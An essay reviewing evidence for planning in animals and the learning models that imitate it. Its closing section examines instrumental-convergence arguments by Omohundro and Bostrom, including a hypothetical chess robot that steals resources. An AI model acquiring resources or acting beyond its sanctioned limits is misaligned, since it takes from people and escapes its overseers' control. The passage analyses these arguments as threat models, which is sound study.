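Kabadayi and Osvath then extended the delay to 17 hours. In two further experiments, they added a small piece of food to the tray. The ravens had to wait 15 minutes to use the object in one experiment, and could use it immediately for a better reward in the other. The table shows how often the ravens took the useful object, with the counts for individual birds added together.

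| Wait before use | Food on the tray | Stone chosen | Bottle cap chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The birds did not always use what they had chosen. After the 15-minute wait in the first experiment, for example, they exchanged 77.6% of the bottle caps. In her ninth trial, one female invented a way to open the box without the stone.

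Kabadayi and Osvath emphasise the first trial of each test, before the birds could have learned that saving an object would be rewarded. All eight first choices were correct, and in six of the eight cases the raven went on to use the object. Kabadayi and Osvath say this rules out habit formation. They also argue that the ravens controlled an impulse to take the small piece of food, since the birds always took it when the tray held no stone or bottle cap.

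The ravens kept the objects by caching them, so the experiment still partly involved food-storing behavior. An urge like the one that makes jays hide stones might explain why a raven still had its stone 15 minutes later, but not why it preferred the stone to the other objects.

### Whether liking the tool is enough

In 2017, Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf responded to the raven study by proposing that training could explain the results. Before a raven first saw the tray, the stone or the bottle cap had repeatedly brought it good food, so the object could have become attractive in its own right through conditioned reinforcement. The raven would then take the stone because it liked it, hide it as ravens do, and drop it into the box when the box reappeared, as it had learned to do. It would not need to think about the box while looking at the tray.

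Conditioned reinforcement easily explains the first trials because the stone acquires its value in training. Unlike mnemonic association, it doesn't require the animal to have saved anything before. Choosing the stone more often than the 25% expected by chance is therefore weak evidence of planning, since conditioned reinforcement would also lead the ravens to prefer it.

The ravens did no worse after 17 hours than after 15 minutes, but this is also weak evidence of planning, because a raven that likes bottle caps will probably still like them the next morning. Choosing the object over a small piece of food isn't decisive either, because an object that has often led to a large treat might be more attractive than a small treat. A raven could therefore pass this test of self-control by taking whatever it wanted most.

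Kabadayi and Osvath's best evidence against this view is the difference between the last two rows of the table. They argue that if the birds valued the stone and bottle cap only in themselves, they should have chosen them equally often whatever the delay. But the share of correct choices rose from about 73% with a delay to 100% without one, which does count against a fixed liking for the objects.

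But the experiments differed in more than the delay. In the one without a wait, the ravens walked past the box or the trading partner on their way to the tray, which reminded them what the object was for. This was also the last of the four experiments, so they had collected more rewards by then. Lind adds that a correct choice now led to food immediately, which should strengthen the preference, though this can't be the whole explanation, because every bird chose correctly from the first trial, before the new arrangement could have taught it anything. The reminder or the extra practice could still explain the result. An experiment that varied only the delay, in random order, would be much more informative.

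Redshaw and his colleagues also objected that the ravens faced the same future problem each time, so they never had to consider which object they would need. Scientific American reports two controls that Redshaw and Taylor suggested. One was to offer a second tool that the raven also associated with good food. The other was to destroy the box and see whether the raven still took the stone. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, states that the study does not demonstrate planning in ravens and calls for experiments that test the alternatives directly.

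In their reply, *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2018) defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no predisposition. The ravens do seem to meet this definition. But an animal can meet it without representing the future if the definition only requires a choice that will pay off later in a place the animal cannot currently see. Lind makes this point with a learning model that cannot simulate the future but reproduces much of what the ravens and apes did.

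Part of the disagreement is about what to call planning. Corda and Zapata (2026) argue that saying an animal anticipates something tells us little, because so many different mechanisms produce anticipation, and they propose a narrower definition for research on the more complex mechanisms. But the disagreement is also empirical, because a raven that pictures the box and a raven that likes stones should behave differently once the box is gone. The original study didn't test this.

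A 2018 experiment with children suggests that a subject may choose the right tool because it likes the tool, without planning ahead. Dickerson, Ainge and Seed showed children a problem and then offered them two objects that they had reason to value, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, although they could remember which problem they had seen. If only one of the objects had been valuable, they might have appeared to be planning.

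### Crows that had to choose the right tool

In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues ran the kind of test that the critics had asked for. The team included Suddendorf and Taylor, who had criticised the raven study, and Clayton, who had defended planning in jays. They registered their design in advance.

The crows first learned which of three tools worked with which apparatus. They could use a stick to get meat out of a tube, drop a stone onto a collapsing platform, or drop a hook into a food dispenser. They then learned the order of events in the experiment. A crow saw one baited apparatus for a minute, then moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later, it could choose one item from a box containing all three tools, a ball and a small piece of food. Ten minutes after choosing, it could return to the apparatus.

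During this second stage of training, the apparatus was always the tube. On some trials it contained meat, which the crows valued highly, and the box contained a bit of apple, so the best choice was the stick. On others the experimenters swapped the meat and the apple, so the best choice was the meat. Of nine crows, three failed to learn how the tools worked and two failed this stage. The other four passed after about 22 trials on average.

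In the test, the crows saw the platform and the dispenser in alternate trials, ten in total. They had never gone through the sequence with either one. A crow that simply preferred the most rewarding tool should have taken the stick, which had been the right tool throughout the preceding stage. Instead, one crow chose the correct tool in 9 of 10 trials and two others in 7. The fourth chose correctly in only 3.

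A crow choosing at random among the five items would be right 20% of the time. The crows never took the ball or the apple, so Boeckle and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the three tools, which raises the chance level to 33%. Three of the four crows still scored significantly above chance. They also showed no sign of improving during the test, so they probably didn't learn the answers from it.

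This is the best evidence for foresight among the tool experiments, because a general liking for a tool cannot explain why the same crow took the stone on one trial and the hook on the next. But a more specific kind of learning might explain it. Each crow already knew that stones go with the platform, so seeing the platform could have made stones more attractive for the next few minutes. The crow would then need to remember the platform, but would not need to expect to see it again.

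Boeckle and colleagues cannot completely rule out associative learning, though they consider it unlikely because of the gaps between seeing the apparatus, choosing the tool and using it. The five minutes before the choice make the associative explanation harder to defend, but the ten minutes after it don't, since by then the crow already has the tool. To settle the question, they suggest removing or destroying the apparatus after the crow has seen it. A crow that only remembers the platform should still take the stone, while one that looks ahead should take the apple. This is essentially the control that Redshaw and Taylor wanted for ravens. A 2021 comment, "New test, old problems", criticised the crow study, and the researchers replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour*.

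New Caledonian crows present some of the same difficulty as jays, because they make and use stick tools in the wild and so specialize in tools as jays specialize in storing food. Boeckle and colleagues point out that nobody has seen wild crows of this species use stones as tools, and that the crows in their experiment only dropped the hook into a slot. The crows must therefore have learned the particular pairings. An evolved talent for learning about tools could still have helped them, and a study of four birds from one island cannot show how widely other animals share that talent.

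In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues gave crows problems that required using one tool to get another. Each stage was out of sight of the others, so the birds had to keep track of things they could not see. The results suggest that the crows can work through several steps, but they presumably wanted the food from the start, so the study does not show that they can plan for a need they do not yet have.

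### A chimpanzee that gathered stones

Some of the most striking evidence comes from untrained animals. Santino, a male chimpanzee at Furuvik Zoo, gathered stones in the morning before visitors arrived and piled them on the side of his island that faced the public. Later in the day he threw them at people. In 2009, Mathias Osvath described this behaviour as planning. No experimenter had designed a procedure to make these stones useful, as one had for the stone in the raven experiment.

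Santino was calm when he collected the stones and agitated when he threw them. *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness* quotes Osvath's argument that an animal plans for a future state only if its main mental state during the preparation differs from the one it will have later. Santino's behaviour seems to meet this condition, and it would count against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis if he really had his later mood in mind. But a squirrel that is well fed when it buries a nut and hungry when it digs it up also meets the condition, so the difference between the two states, though necessary for this kind of planning, cannot show what caused the preparation.

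Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, report that Santino later began to hide his stones. He put them under heaps of hay he had made near the visitors' area, or behind objects already there, and held back the display that usually warned people to move away. He could then throw from close range before the crowd retreated. Osvath and Karvonen think they saw the first time he did this. They consider the hiding important because he was bringing about a new kind of event, whereas his earlier piles had prepared him for something that happened every day.

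The first occasion is the most interesting, because learning from success could explain the later ones. A chimpanzee that happens to leave stones under some hay, and then gets a satisfying reaction from a surprised crowd, has a good reason to do it again. But one occasion makes it very hard to tell whether the animal had an idea or was lucky. Santino's case shows that a chimpanzee can come to store weapons hours in advance, but not how common this ability is or how he acquired it, because nobody can go back and vary his past experiences.

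In *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, Mulcahy (2018) experimented with a single male orangutan that had invented the habit of hanging up a raking tool when he was not using it. The orangutan mostly hung it up when he could expect to need it again soon, and rarely did so when he could not. This makes it unlikely that he simply liked hanging things up, but leaves open whether he imagined using the tool again or had learned to secure it whenever there were signs that more food was coming.

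### Early breakfasts and other field evidence

Researchers have also looked for planning in the daily movements of wild apes. Thom and Clayton discuss a study by Karline Janmaat and colleagues, who followed five wild female chimpanzees in a West African forest for a total of 275 days. Some fruits, such as figs, attract many competitors and soon run out. The chimpanzees left their nests earlier, often before sunrise, when they were going to eat such fruit for breakfast, especially if it was far away. The evening before, they also tended to build their nests in the direction of that fruit.

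Warm mornings alone don't explain this, because Janmaat and colleagues took temperature and other general conditions into account. The results suggest that the chimpanzees knew where the fruit was and how urgent it was to get there. But a chimpanzee that wakes up hungry is acting on a present need when it sets off, even if the tree is an hour away. Where the chimpanzees nested is more relevant to foresight, since they chose the spot the evening before, but they may have learned over many years that sleeping near figs leads to a good breakfast.

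Wild male orangutans give long calls that indicate which way they will travel over roughly the next day, and other orangutans adjust their movements in response. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* takes this as strong evidence of an ability to plan, whatever the mechanism. But a male that faces the way he is already heading, and usually keeps going, might produce the same correlation between calls and later travel without having tomorrow's route in mind.

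Field correlations like these can show something that laboratory work cannot easily show, that apes' behaviour takes account of conditions some hours away in circumstances that matter to them. However, they do not control for what each animal has learned. Five females with decades of experience in one forest have had many chances to discover which habits lead to figs.

Zanutto and colleagues studied bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where they put a large log with food in its holes into each of two forested enclosures. Nobody had seen these bonobos use sticks to extract food before. Over nine days, 34 of the 48 used tools at the logs, and 28 arrived at least once already carrying a tool or suitable material. The researchers recorded 94 such arrivals and regard them as evidence of planning.

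The bonobos probably brought many of the sticks to the log intending to use them there, since the food was harder to reach without one. But bonobos at this sanctuary also drag branches around for other reasons, and in each group, the first bonobo to bring suitable material did not make it into a tool. Bonobos arrived with tools more often as the experiment went on, as we would expect if they were learning what worked. They could also go to the log whenever they liked, so a bonobo carrying a stick there may already have wanted the food.

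### Where preparation breaks down

Suddendorf and colleagues discuss dolphins that solved some problems requiring preparation but failed to fetch a stick first when they needed one for a later step. The dolphins kept making mistakes even after many trials. Suddendorf and colleagues conclude that dolphins can plan to some extent but have quite restricted foresight.

The dolphins seem to have had trouble putting the steps in the right order. Their mistakes are hard to attribute to a lack of interest in the distant future, because the reward was part of the immediate task. Their failure shows that success on one task is a poor guide to success on the next, even for a clever animal with many opportunities to learn. It doesn't prove that dolphins never look ahead, since a stick may be unnatural for them to fetch.

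Apes have a different difficulty when an event has two possible outcomes. Redshaw and Suddendorf dropped treats into a tube that forked into two exits, so the only sure way to catch a treat was to hold a hand under each. Apes generally covered only one exit, as two-year-old children do. Some apes covered both with experience, but then went back to using one hand. They may not have considered both possibilities, or they may not have minded missing a treat enough to use a second hand.

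## Computer simulations of the planning experiments

Some explanations of the planning experiments do not involve foresight. A raven may take a stone because it has come to like stones, and a jay may store more peanuts because it once enjoyed digging one up. These explanations are simple to state, but it is less clear whether such processes could produce the experimental results, such as a raven passing up food for a bottle cap. Several researchers have therefore written the explanations as computer programs and put simulated animals through the experiments.

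### A model that learns to value tools

Lind simulated Mulcahy and Call's study of apes and Kabadayi and Osvath's study of ravens. His simulated animals move from one state (a situation they can perceive) to another by performing actions. In the tool tasks, they have to learn this sequence:

tool → take tool → apparatus → use tool → reward

The animal stores two kinds of value. The value v belongs to an action in a particular state, such as taking a tool when one is in view. The value w belongs to the state itself and represents conditioned reinforcement, so the w of a tool measures how attractive the tool has become. When the animal performs an action in state S and reaches a new state S′, it updates both values:

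Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here Δv is the change in the value of the action, and Δw is the change in the value of S. The inborn value of the new state is u′, which is high for food and zero for a stone, and w′ is the value it has gained through learning. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the animal's estimate moves towards the new evidence.

The probability that the animal performs action B depends on the values of all the actions it could perform:

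P(B) = exp(βv_B) / (sum of exp(βv) over all available actions)

The number β controls how much the animal explores. If β is 0, the animal chooses at random, and if β is large, it nearly always performs the action with the highest value.

Lind set α to 0.2, the reward to 6 and the starting value of every action to 1. Suppose w starts at 0, and ignore the small cost Lind attached to each action. On the first trial, the animal takes the tool and arrives at the apparatus, which has no value yet, so the value of taking the tool falls from 1 to 0.8. The animal then uses the tool and gets the reward, which raises the apparatus's w from 0 to 1.2. On the second trial, taking the tool leads to something the animal already values, so the tool starts to gain value too.

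| After trial | w of the apparatus | w of the tool | v of taking the tool | v of taking the tool if the model has no w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2.928 | 0.624 | 1.136 | 0.512 |

The value of the food spreads backwards, first to the apparatus and then to the tool. At each point the animal learns only from the step it has just taken, so it never has to look further ahead. The last column shows simple stimulus-response learning, which has only the first equation and no w. The animal still learns to use a tool at the apparatus, but it gradually stops taking tools because no reward follows immediately.

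This also explains how a simulated animal can resist temptation. Suppose that the values of taking things eventually settle at 6 for the tool, 2 for a small piece of food and 0 for each of three useless objects. With β at 1, as in Lind's simulations, the probability of taking the tool is

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + 3) ≈ 0.97

The simulated animal leaves the food on the tray about 97% of the time, although it does not imagine a later meal. Lind included a time step for every minute of delay, but the stored values do not fade, so a long wait does not change the result.

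### How well the simulations fitted

Lind ran each simulation with 500 subjects, which chose the useful object much more often than the useless ones, as the real animals had. In the bottle-cap task, the ravens had 35 practice trials, and Lind assumed that they had also tried the useless objects five times without success. Under the simplified assumptions of the example, 35 successful trials raise the value of taking the cap to about 5.98, and five failures lower the value of taking a useless object to about 0.33. The bird should then choose the cap about 99% of the time from the first test onwards, and the real ravens chose it 143 times out of 144.

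The simulations also reproduced several differences between experiments. The apes improved over the two experiments with the tube and did worse when the tool changed to a hook, which they had practised with less. The ravens did better than the apes, and the simulated ravens likewise did better than the simulated apes. Lind attributes this to the ravens' training, which included more practice and a chance to learn that the other objects were useless. Comparing the two studies therefore provides poor evidence that ravens plan better than apes.

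When there was food on the tray, the simulated ravens chose the useful object more often if they could use it immediately than if they had to wait. The real birds had done the same, which Kabadayi and Osvath took as evidence that they didn't merely like the object. Lind points out that a raven in the delayed task got nothing when it chose the object and got food only when it used the object later, so only every second choice could lead to a reward. Without the delay, every choice could, which raised the object's value.

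The simulations fit other results less well. The simulated ravens did worse than real ones with the stone. Lind suggests this is because the hand-raised ravens had years of experience with people and objects, while his simulated birds started with none. With the bottle cap, the simulated birds showed more self-control than the real ones. They almost never preferred the small piece of food, while the real birds failed to choose the cap in more than a quarter of the delayed trials. Lind's model also overestimated how often apes would bring back a hook they no longer needed. He could reduce the error by increasing the penalty for actions in the model, but a better fit achieved by adjusting the model after seeing the result is only weak evidence for it.

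The results depend heavily on some of the settings. Nobody had measured how much the ravens preferred the large reward to the small one, so Lind chose values of 6 and 2. If the small reward were worth 5, the probability of taking the tool in the example would drop from 97% to about 73%, which happens to match how often the real ravens took it in the delayed task. If β were 0.2 instead of 1, the animal would take the tool less than half the time. The general pattern is more convincing than any exact match, especially because Lind used the same learning settings for both species.

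The model without conditioned reinforcement (w) failed in both studies. Its simulated ravens increasingly chose the small piece of food, because a stone or bottle cap could never become valuable to them. A model that includes conditioned reinforcement is sufficient to produce the main results, so researchers who rule out only the simpler kind of learning have not ruled out associative learning in general. The simulations do not prove that apes and ravens work this way, because an animal that planned would also have taken the stone.

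Lind also decided what the simulated animals could perceive and do. A simulated raven recognises the stone on the tray as the same kind of thing as the stone from its training, and its possible actions include taking and using it. Real animals have to pick out the relevant objects and actions for themselves. The model also has no basis for choosing among new tools, such as those the Osvaths offered their apes, unless the modeller adds a rule for treating similar objects alike. To match the New Caledonian crows, it would also need to include a memory of the last apparatus in the current state.

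### Stored values and models of the world

Lind's model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward. Brea and colleagues distinguish three approaches. Experience directly changes a model-free agent's tendencies to act, and the agent keeps no other record of what happened. A model-based agent learns how the world works, for instance that dropping a stone into the box releases food, and can use this knowledge to work out what to do. A buffer-based agent stores the sequence of past events and can replay it later. Foresight requires something like a model-based or buffer-based approach.

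The difference shows when the world changes. Suppose that all the values in Lind's model have settled at 6 and the apparatus then stops giving food. On the first trial after the change, the animal takes the tool but gets no food, and the value of the apparatus drops to 4.8. The value of taking the tool stays at 6 until the second trial, when it falls only to 5.76. An animal with a model of the world could give up the tool as soon as it learned that the apparatus was empty, because it would calculate the tool's value from what the tool can now do.

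This is why critics of the raven study wanted to destroy the box and see whether the birds still took the stone. As a related precaution, Lind recommends giving no rewards during the test, so that the animals cannot learn the right answer while researchers are trying to find out what they already knew.

Lind finds it paradoxical that AI researchers credit associative learning with beating people at Go and chess, while many animal researchers consider it too simple to explain what ravens do. But the Go and chess programs he cites also search through possible future moves, using the rules of the game as a model of the world, which weakens the comparison. His other example, a program that learned to play video games, is closer to his simulated ravens because it chose its moves from learned values without searching ahead. However, model-free training can still produce planning, which researchers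 have found inside some artificial networks that had no built-in search procedure.

### Simulated jays

Lind left out caching birds, partly because his model has no changing motives such as hunger. Brea and colleagues modelled these birds. They rewrote 28 published experiments in a common programming language, collected 1,568 measurements from the original papers, and compared these with the behaviour of several kinds of simulated jay.

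Their main version, the Plastic Caching Model, has a separate hunger level for each food and a memory of what the bird hid, where, and how long ago. It also has a caching weight, here called c, for each combination of food and hiding place. A higher weight makes the bird more likely to store that food there. The weight lies between 0 and 1 and changes when the bird looks for its food:

| What the bird finds | Change in c |
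|---|---|
| Nothing | −a₁c |
| Spoiled food | −a₂c |
| Fresh food | +a₃p(1 − c) |

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are learning rates, and p is the bird's current inclination to eat the food it has found. The formula expresses mnemonic association, since the outcome changes the weight that influenced the bird's earlier decision.

The quantity p allows the model to handle the satiety experiments. Suppose a jay that has eaten plenty of kibble now digs up both kibble and peanuts. If both weights are 0.5, a₃ is 0.5, and p is 0.8 for peanuts and 0.1 for kibble, the peanut weight rises to 0.7 and the kibble weight only to 0.525. The weights store this effect of the jay's current appetite, so it will be more inclined to hide peanuts in that tray next time, even though its appetite may be different by then.

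That rule cannot explain Raby's breakfast experiments, in which the birds had no earlier chance to recover food. For these, Brea and colleagues added a form of compensatory caching. While a bird is very hungry for a food, its weights for storing that food in the available places slowly rise towards 1. They let the time constant of this process range from 100 to 500 minutes. At 300 minutes, three mornings of two hours' hunger would raise a weight of 0.5 to about 0.85. In the room with breakfast, the weight would hardly change because the bird soon eats. On the sixth evening, the simulated jay stores its nuts in the room where it has been hungry, without any expectation about the next morning.

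The rival version, the Planning-By-Replay Model, replaces the weights with a record of past events, including the trays the bird saw, how hungry it was and what it found. Before the bird hides food in a tray, it searches the record for moments when the recent sequence of trays resembled the present one. It then plays events forward from there, up to six entries ahead, until it comes to the same tray. Hunger or fresh food at that point makes the bird more likely to store food in the tray, and stolen or spoiled food makes it less likely, though events further ahead count for less.

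This is a modest kind of planning, because the bird assumes that the future will repeat some stretch of its past. But unlike the bird with caching weights, it looks ahead while deciding where to hide the food.

Brea and colleagues also removed parts of the Plastic Caching Model to find out which experiments depended on them:

| Simulated bird | 5 satiety experiments | 11 memory experiments | 11 planning experiments |
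|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic Caching Model | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Planning-By-Replay Model | Fits | Fits | Fits, but no better |
| Fixed caching weights | Fits | Fits | Worse |
| Fixed weights and no memory | Fits | Worse | Worse |
| Fixed weights, no memory and no hunger | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The remaining experiment was a control. The satiety experiments in this table tested only how eating one food affects what a bird then eats or stores. The studies by Correia and by Cheke in which jays had to store food for a later appetite count as planning experiments.

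The table supports the view that jays change how they store food in response to experience. It does not show whether they do this by planning or through learned weights, because both fit. Brea and colleagues conclude that mental time travel is not necessary to explain the experiments. This follows from their results, but the stronger conclusion that jays don't plan would not. Brea and colleagues also acknowledge that the replay model is only one way to build a planner. A better one might fit more closely.

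### What a good fit is worth

Brea and colleagues counted an experiment as reproduced if its one to three most important statistical tests were each significant, or not significant, in both the simulation and the real birds. The Plastic Caching Model met this standard 48% to 55% of the time at the original sample sizes, and 85% to 90% of the time with ten times as many simulated birds.

The low first figure mostly reflects the limits of the experiments. Even if the model were exactly right about jays, repeating a published study with the same number of birds would produce the same pattern of significant results only about half the time. Brea and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Canada jays failed the breakfast test, as that study had only six birds. But the Canada jays preferred to store food in the opposite place, which a small sample explains less easily than it would a missing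 effect.

The models were also quite flexible. They have between 8 and 45 parameters, depending on the version, and Brea and colleagues adjusted both the average and the spread of each one across the simulated birds. They did this separately for every experiment, except for one connected series. One of Raby's experiments had only five measurements, so a good fit to it alone means little. When the same settings were used for all the experiments, the models could not reproduce how much the results varied between experiments. Brea and colleagues suggest that the season or some other unrecorded influence might explain this variation.

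One objection to combining compensatory caching with mnemonic association was that nobody had specified which process dominates when the two disagree. The Plastic Caching Model specifies this, because both processes act on the same weight and the faster one has more effect. But the speeds can differ between experiments, so the model can largely be fitted to whichever process dominated instead of predicting it. This flexibility had limits, since no adjustment made the version with fixed weights fit the results.

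An earlier model shows why a model that fits the data well still needs a direct test. Scrub jays often move their food if another bird watched them hide it, and some researchers take this as a sign that jays understand what others know. *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* (van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) proposes that the jays are simply stressed. Its "virtual bird" stores more food when stressed. Onlookers, especially dominant ones, cause it stress, and so does failing to find its own food.

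In the simulation, a watched bird moves its worms around during the first session, so it remembers hiding food in many places that are now empty. When it later searches those places and finds nothing, its stress rises and it moves its food again. The virtual birds moved more food after being watched than after being alone, and more after being watched by a dominant bird than by a subordinate one, as real jays had. They did this without remembering, at recovery, that they had been watched. The model had only three adjustable parameters, which were the same in both simulated experiments, so it was much more tightly constrained than the later caching models.

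Van der Vaart and colleagues said that their results showed only that reasoning about other minds was unnecessary. They also listed four predictions, including that any source of stress should increase caching. Thom and Clayton (2013) tested this prediction with eight scrub jays in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*. The birds hid about 14 peanuts each on average, and the experimenters secretly took them all. Each bird then got its empty tray back, along with a new tray and 40 more peanuts. The birds stored no more of these peanuts than they did in a comparison trial, where the old tray was one they had never had food to hide in.

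The jays had evidently noticed the theft, because they put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the robbed tray. In another experiment, they hid marked peanuts in a single tray, some while another bird watched and some in private. They later moved more of the peanuts they had hidden while watched than of those they had hidden in private. Stress about missing food cannot easily explain why a jay would choose those peanuts over others in the same tray.

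Thom and Clayton's test was fair even though they did not measure stress itself, because in the model missing food causes stress. They did not count how often the birds moved each item during the first session, so another of the four predictions remains untested. Still, the model's central assumption looks wrong, even though its simulated birds behaved very much like real ones.

### Experiments that could separate learned weights from planning

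Brea and colleagues used their simulations to propose a new experiment, and expect that a moderate number of birds would be enough to distinguish the Plastic Caching Model from the replay model. It would help to test whether the other trays a bird saw earlier in the day affect its tendency to store peanuts in tray A. In the Plastic Caching Model they do not, because that tendency depends on the bird's weights for tray A and its present hunger.

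Suppose experimenters always empty tray A after a morning with a red tray in the cage, and tray B after a morning with a blue one. If red and blue mornings are equally common and come in random order, the weights for A and B should end up about the same, so the bird should show no consistent preference. After a red morning, by contrast, the replay model finds earlier red mornings in its record, plays them forward to the empty tray A, and stores its food in B.

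A jay that did the same would refute the weight model in its present form. But the jay might not be planning, because with enough trials it could learn to associate red mornings directly with avoiding A. That explanation would be harder to defend if the bird learned about the colours from trays that the experimenters had filled, and then chose correctly on the first day it could hide food itself.

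Another weakness of the weight model is its inflexible memory. *A Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning Model of Food Caching Behaviour in Birds* (Brea and Gerstner, 2019), an early version that covered 22 experiments, describes the simulated birds as "memory-augmented stimulus-response machines". Such a bird can remember the food in a hiding place when it sees the place, but it cannot recall where it hid a worm just because it wants one. Brea and Gerstner say that evidence of more flexible memory could prove the model wrong. An example would be a jay that wanted a worm and recalled a distant hiding place with nothing in view to remind it.

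They also note that a general-purpose learning system might eventually discover how to store and recover food, but would need far more practice than their specialised one. Young pinyon jays begin caching at about six weeks old, so natural selection has probably supplied much of the ability. The programmer gave the simulated birds a readiness to hide food, a memory designed for caching and a rule for learning from what they find, so their success depends on much built-in structure as well as on learning.

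### Recordings from the brains of chickadees

Behaviour alone may never show how a bird remembers its stores, but researchers can now record its brain activity. Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues (2024), in *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, recorded from the hippocampus of black-capped chickadees as they moved freely around an arena 76 centimetres square with 128 hiding places, each under a rubber flap. In a typical session a bird hid roughly 70 to 150 seeds, which gave the researchers many memories with known starting times.

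More than half of the recorded cells were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular area. Neighbouring hiding places produced similar patterns of place-cell activity. When a bird hid a seed, another kind of pattern appeared for about a second. Most of the excitatory cells stopped firing, while a few fired very strongly. A typical excitatory cell fired above its average rate only about 7% of the times the bird hid a seed. Each time, a different small set of cells was active, and Chettih and colleagues call this set a barcode.

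About 30% of the cells contributed strongly to the barcodes, though this figure depends on the threshold used. The same cells could also act as place cells, so there is no special class of barcode cells. Two hiding places only 5 centimetres apart had unrelated barcodes, although their place-cell patterns were alike. Even two acts of hiding in the same place had somewhat different barcodes, and the difference grew when the bird had hidden other seeds there in between. After the first few minutes, the passage of time alone did not increase the difference.

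When the bird came back for a seed, the barcode from when it hid that seed became active again. The barcode matched this retrieval better than earlier or later retrievals from the same place, even after 45 minutes. It also returned, more weakly, when the bird only lifted the flap to look, but it hardly appeared when the bird landed beside the hiding place without opening it.

This lends some support to the learning explanation of caching. Mnemonic association only works if the memory of a particular act of hiding is active when the bird discovers how that act turned out, and the barcodes look very much like such a memory. But the recordings do not show that the memory changes where the bird hides its next seed. They covered about an hour, while the jays in the planning experiments often waited a day or more. They also came from chickadees, which belong to a different family from jays. Finally,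 the recordings cannot test how the simulated jays keep track of days. In the simulation by Brea and colleagues, each memory passes from one group of cells to another overnight.

It is unknown whether chickadees use these memories to plan. The barcode began to return only about a quarter of a second before the bird's beak touched the flap, when the bird had already arrived. Chettih and colleagues point out that an animal should also recall a store when it decides where to go, and that they have not shown this. In *Chickadees are Memory Geniuses. Their Barcode-Like Neural Activity May Be To Thank*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Chettih says the researchers want to find moments when a bird is thinking about a place it has not yet reached.

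Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, argue that the current evidence fits cued recall better than free recall. In cued recall, the bird has to see the hiding place before it remembers the seed, much as the simulated jays do. This could suit chickadees well, because they store food in the kinds of places where they regularly look for it, and a bird that remembers a seed whenever it comes near one doesn't have to plan a special trip.

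However, the experiment may have missed earlier recall. Every hiding place was visible from everywhere in the arena, whereas wild marsh tits usually leave at least 2 metres between their stores. Chettih and colleagues also aligned their recordings to the moment of arrival and averaged them. If a bird remembered one seed three seconds before arriving and another twelve seconds before, the average could hide both. Smulders and Cheng therefore suggest searching for the barcode separately before each retrieval, perhaps up to 20 seconds back, and especially when the bird is looking elsewhere.

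The bird's route alone would not show that it had remembered a seed before setting off. Applegate and Aronov (2022) point out in *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* that an animal that uses memory to find food may also search opportunistically or favour certain parts of its surroundings. A barcode that appeared before the bird set off and matched the hiding place it then chose would be much better evidence.

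Even this would show only that the chickadee was planning how to get a seed, probably one it already wanted. Foresight in caching would have to occur earlier, when the bird hides the seed and might be anticipating later hunger. The recordings from that moment show where the bird was, that it had just left a seed, and which act of hiding it was, but not whether it expected to need the seed.

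## What the comparison between animals and trained AI assumes

The best-known argument that AI systems will gather resources is about systems that have a goal and can work out that resources would help them achieve it. Training might produce such a system, or it might produce one that gathers resources without this reasoning, more like a squirrel with an urge to bury nuts.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to gather resources

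In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He expects it to try to steal resources unless its designers are very careful. He reasons that space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, and that the robot has no built-in concern for anyone it hurts.

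The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the argument more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. For example, an AI might care only about calculating the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring resources is one of these means, since an agent that calculates pi can always calculate more digits with another computer.

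To predict from this that a particular AI system will gather resources, we have to assume four things:

1. The system has a goal that guides what it does.
2. More resources would make it more likely to achieve that goal.
3. The system recognises this.
4. The benefit outweighs the cost, including the cost to anything else the system cares about.

If all four are true, the system will gather resources even if nobody trained it to. Bostrom explicitly says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize the instrumental reasons they have. He mainly discusses a superintelligence, an AI that reasons about means and ends far better than any human.

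A squirrel also has a reason to bury nuts, but that reason can't be what makes it dig if the squirrel doesn't recognise it. The convergence argument therefore explains accumulation only in an agent that has foresight as defined here, meaning that it represents its goal and recognises that resources would help achieve it.

Omohundro used the word "drive" for any tendency that will be present unless someone counteracts it. Bostrom thinks the word wrongly suggests an inner urge, and points out that people file tax returns to avoid trouble, without having a drive to file them. The AI in his argument would likewise gather resources because they serve its goals, without having an urge to gather them. A squirrel burying a nut seems much closer to having a drive in the ordinary sense.

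### Gathering because it paid in the past

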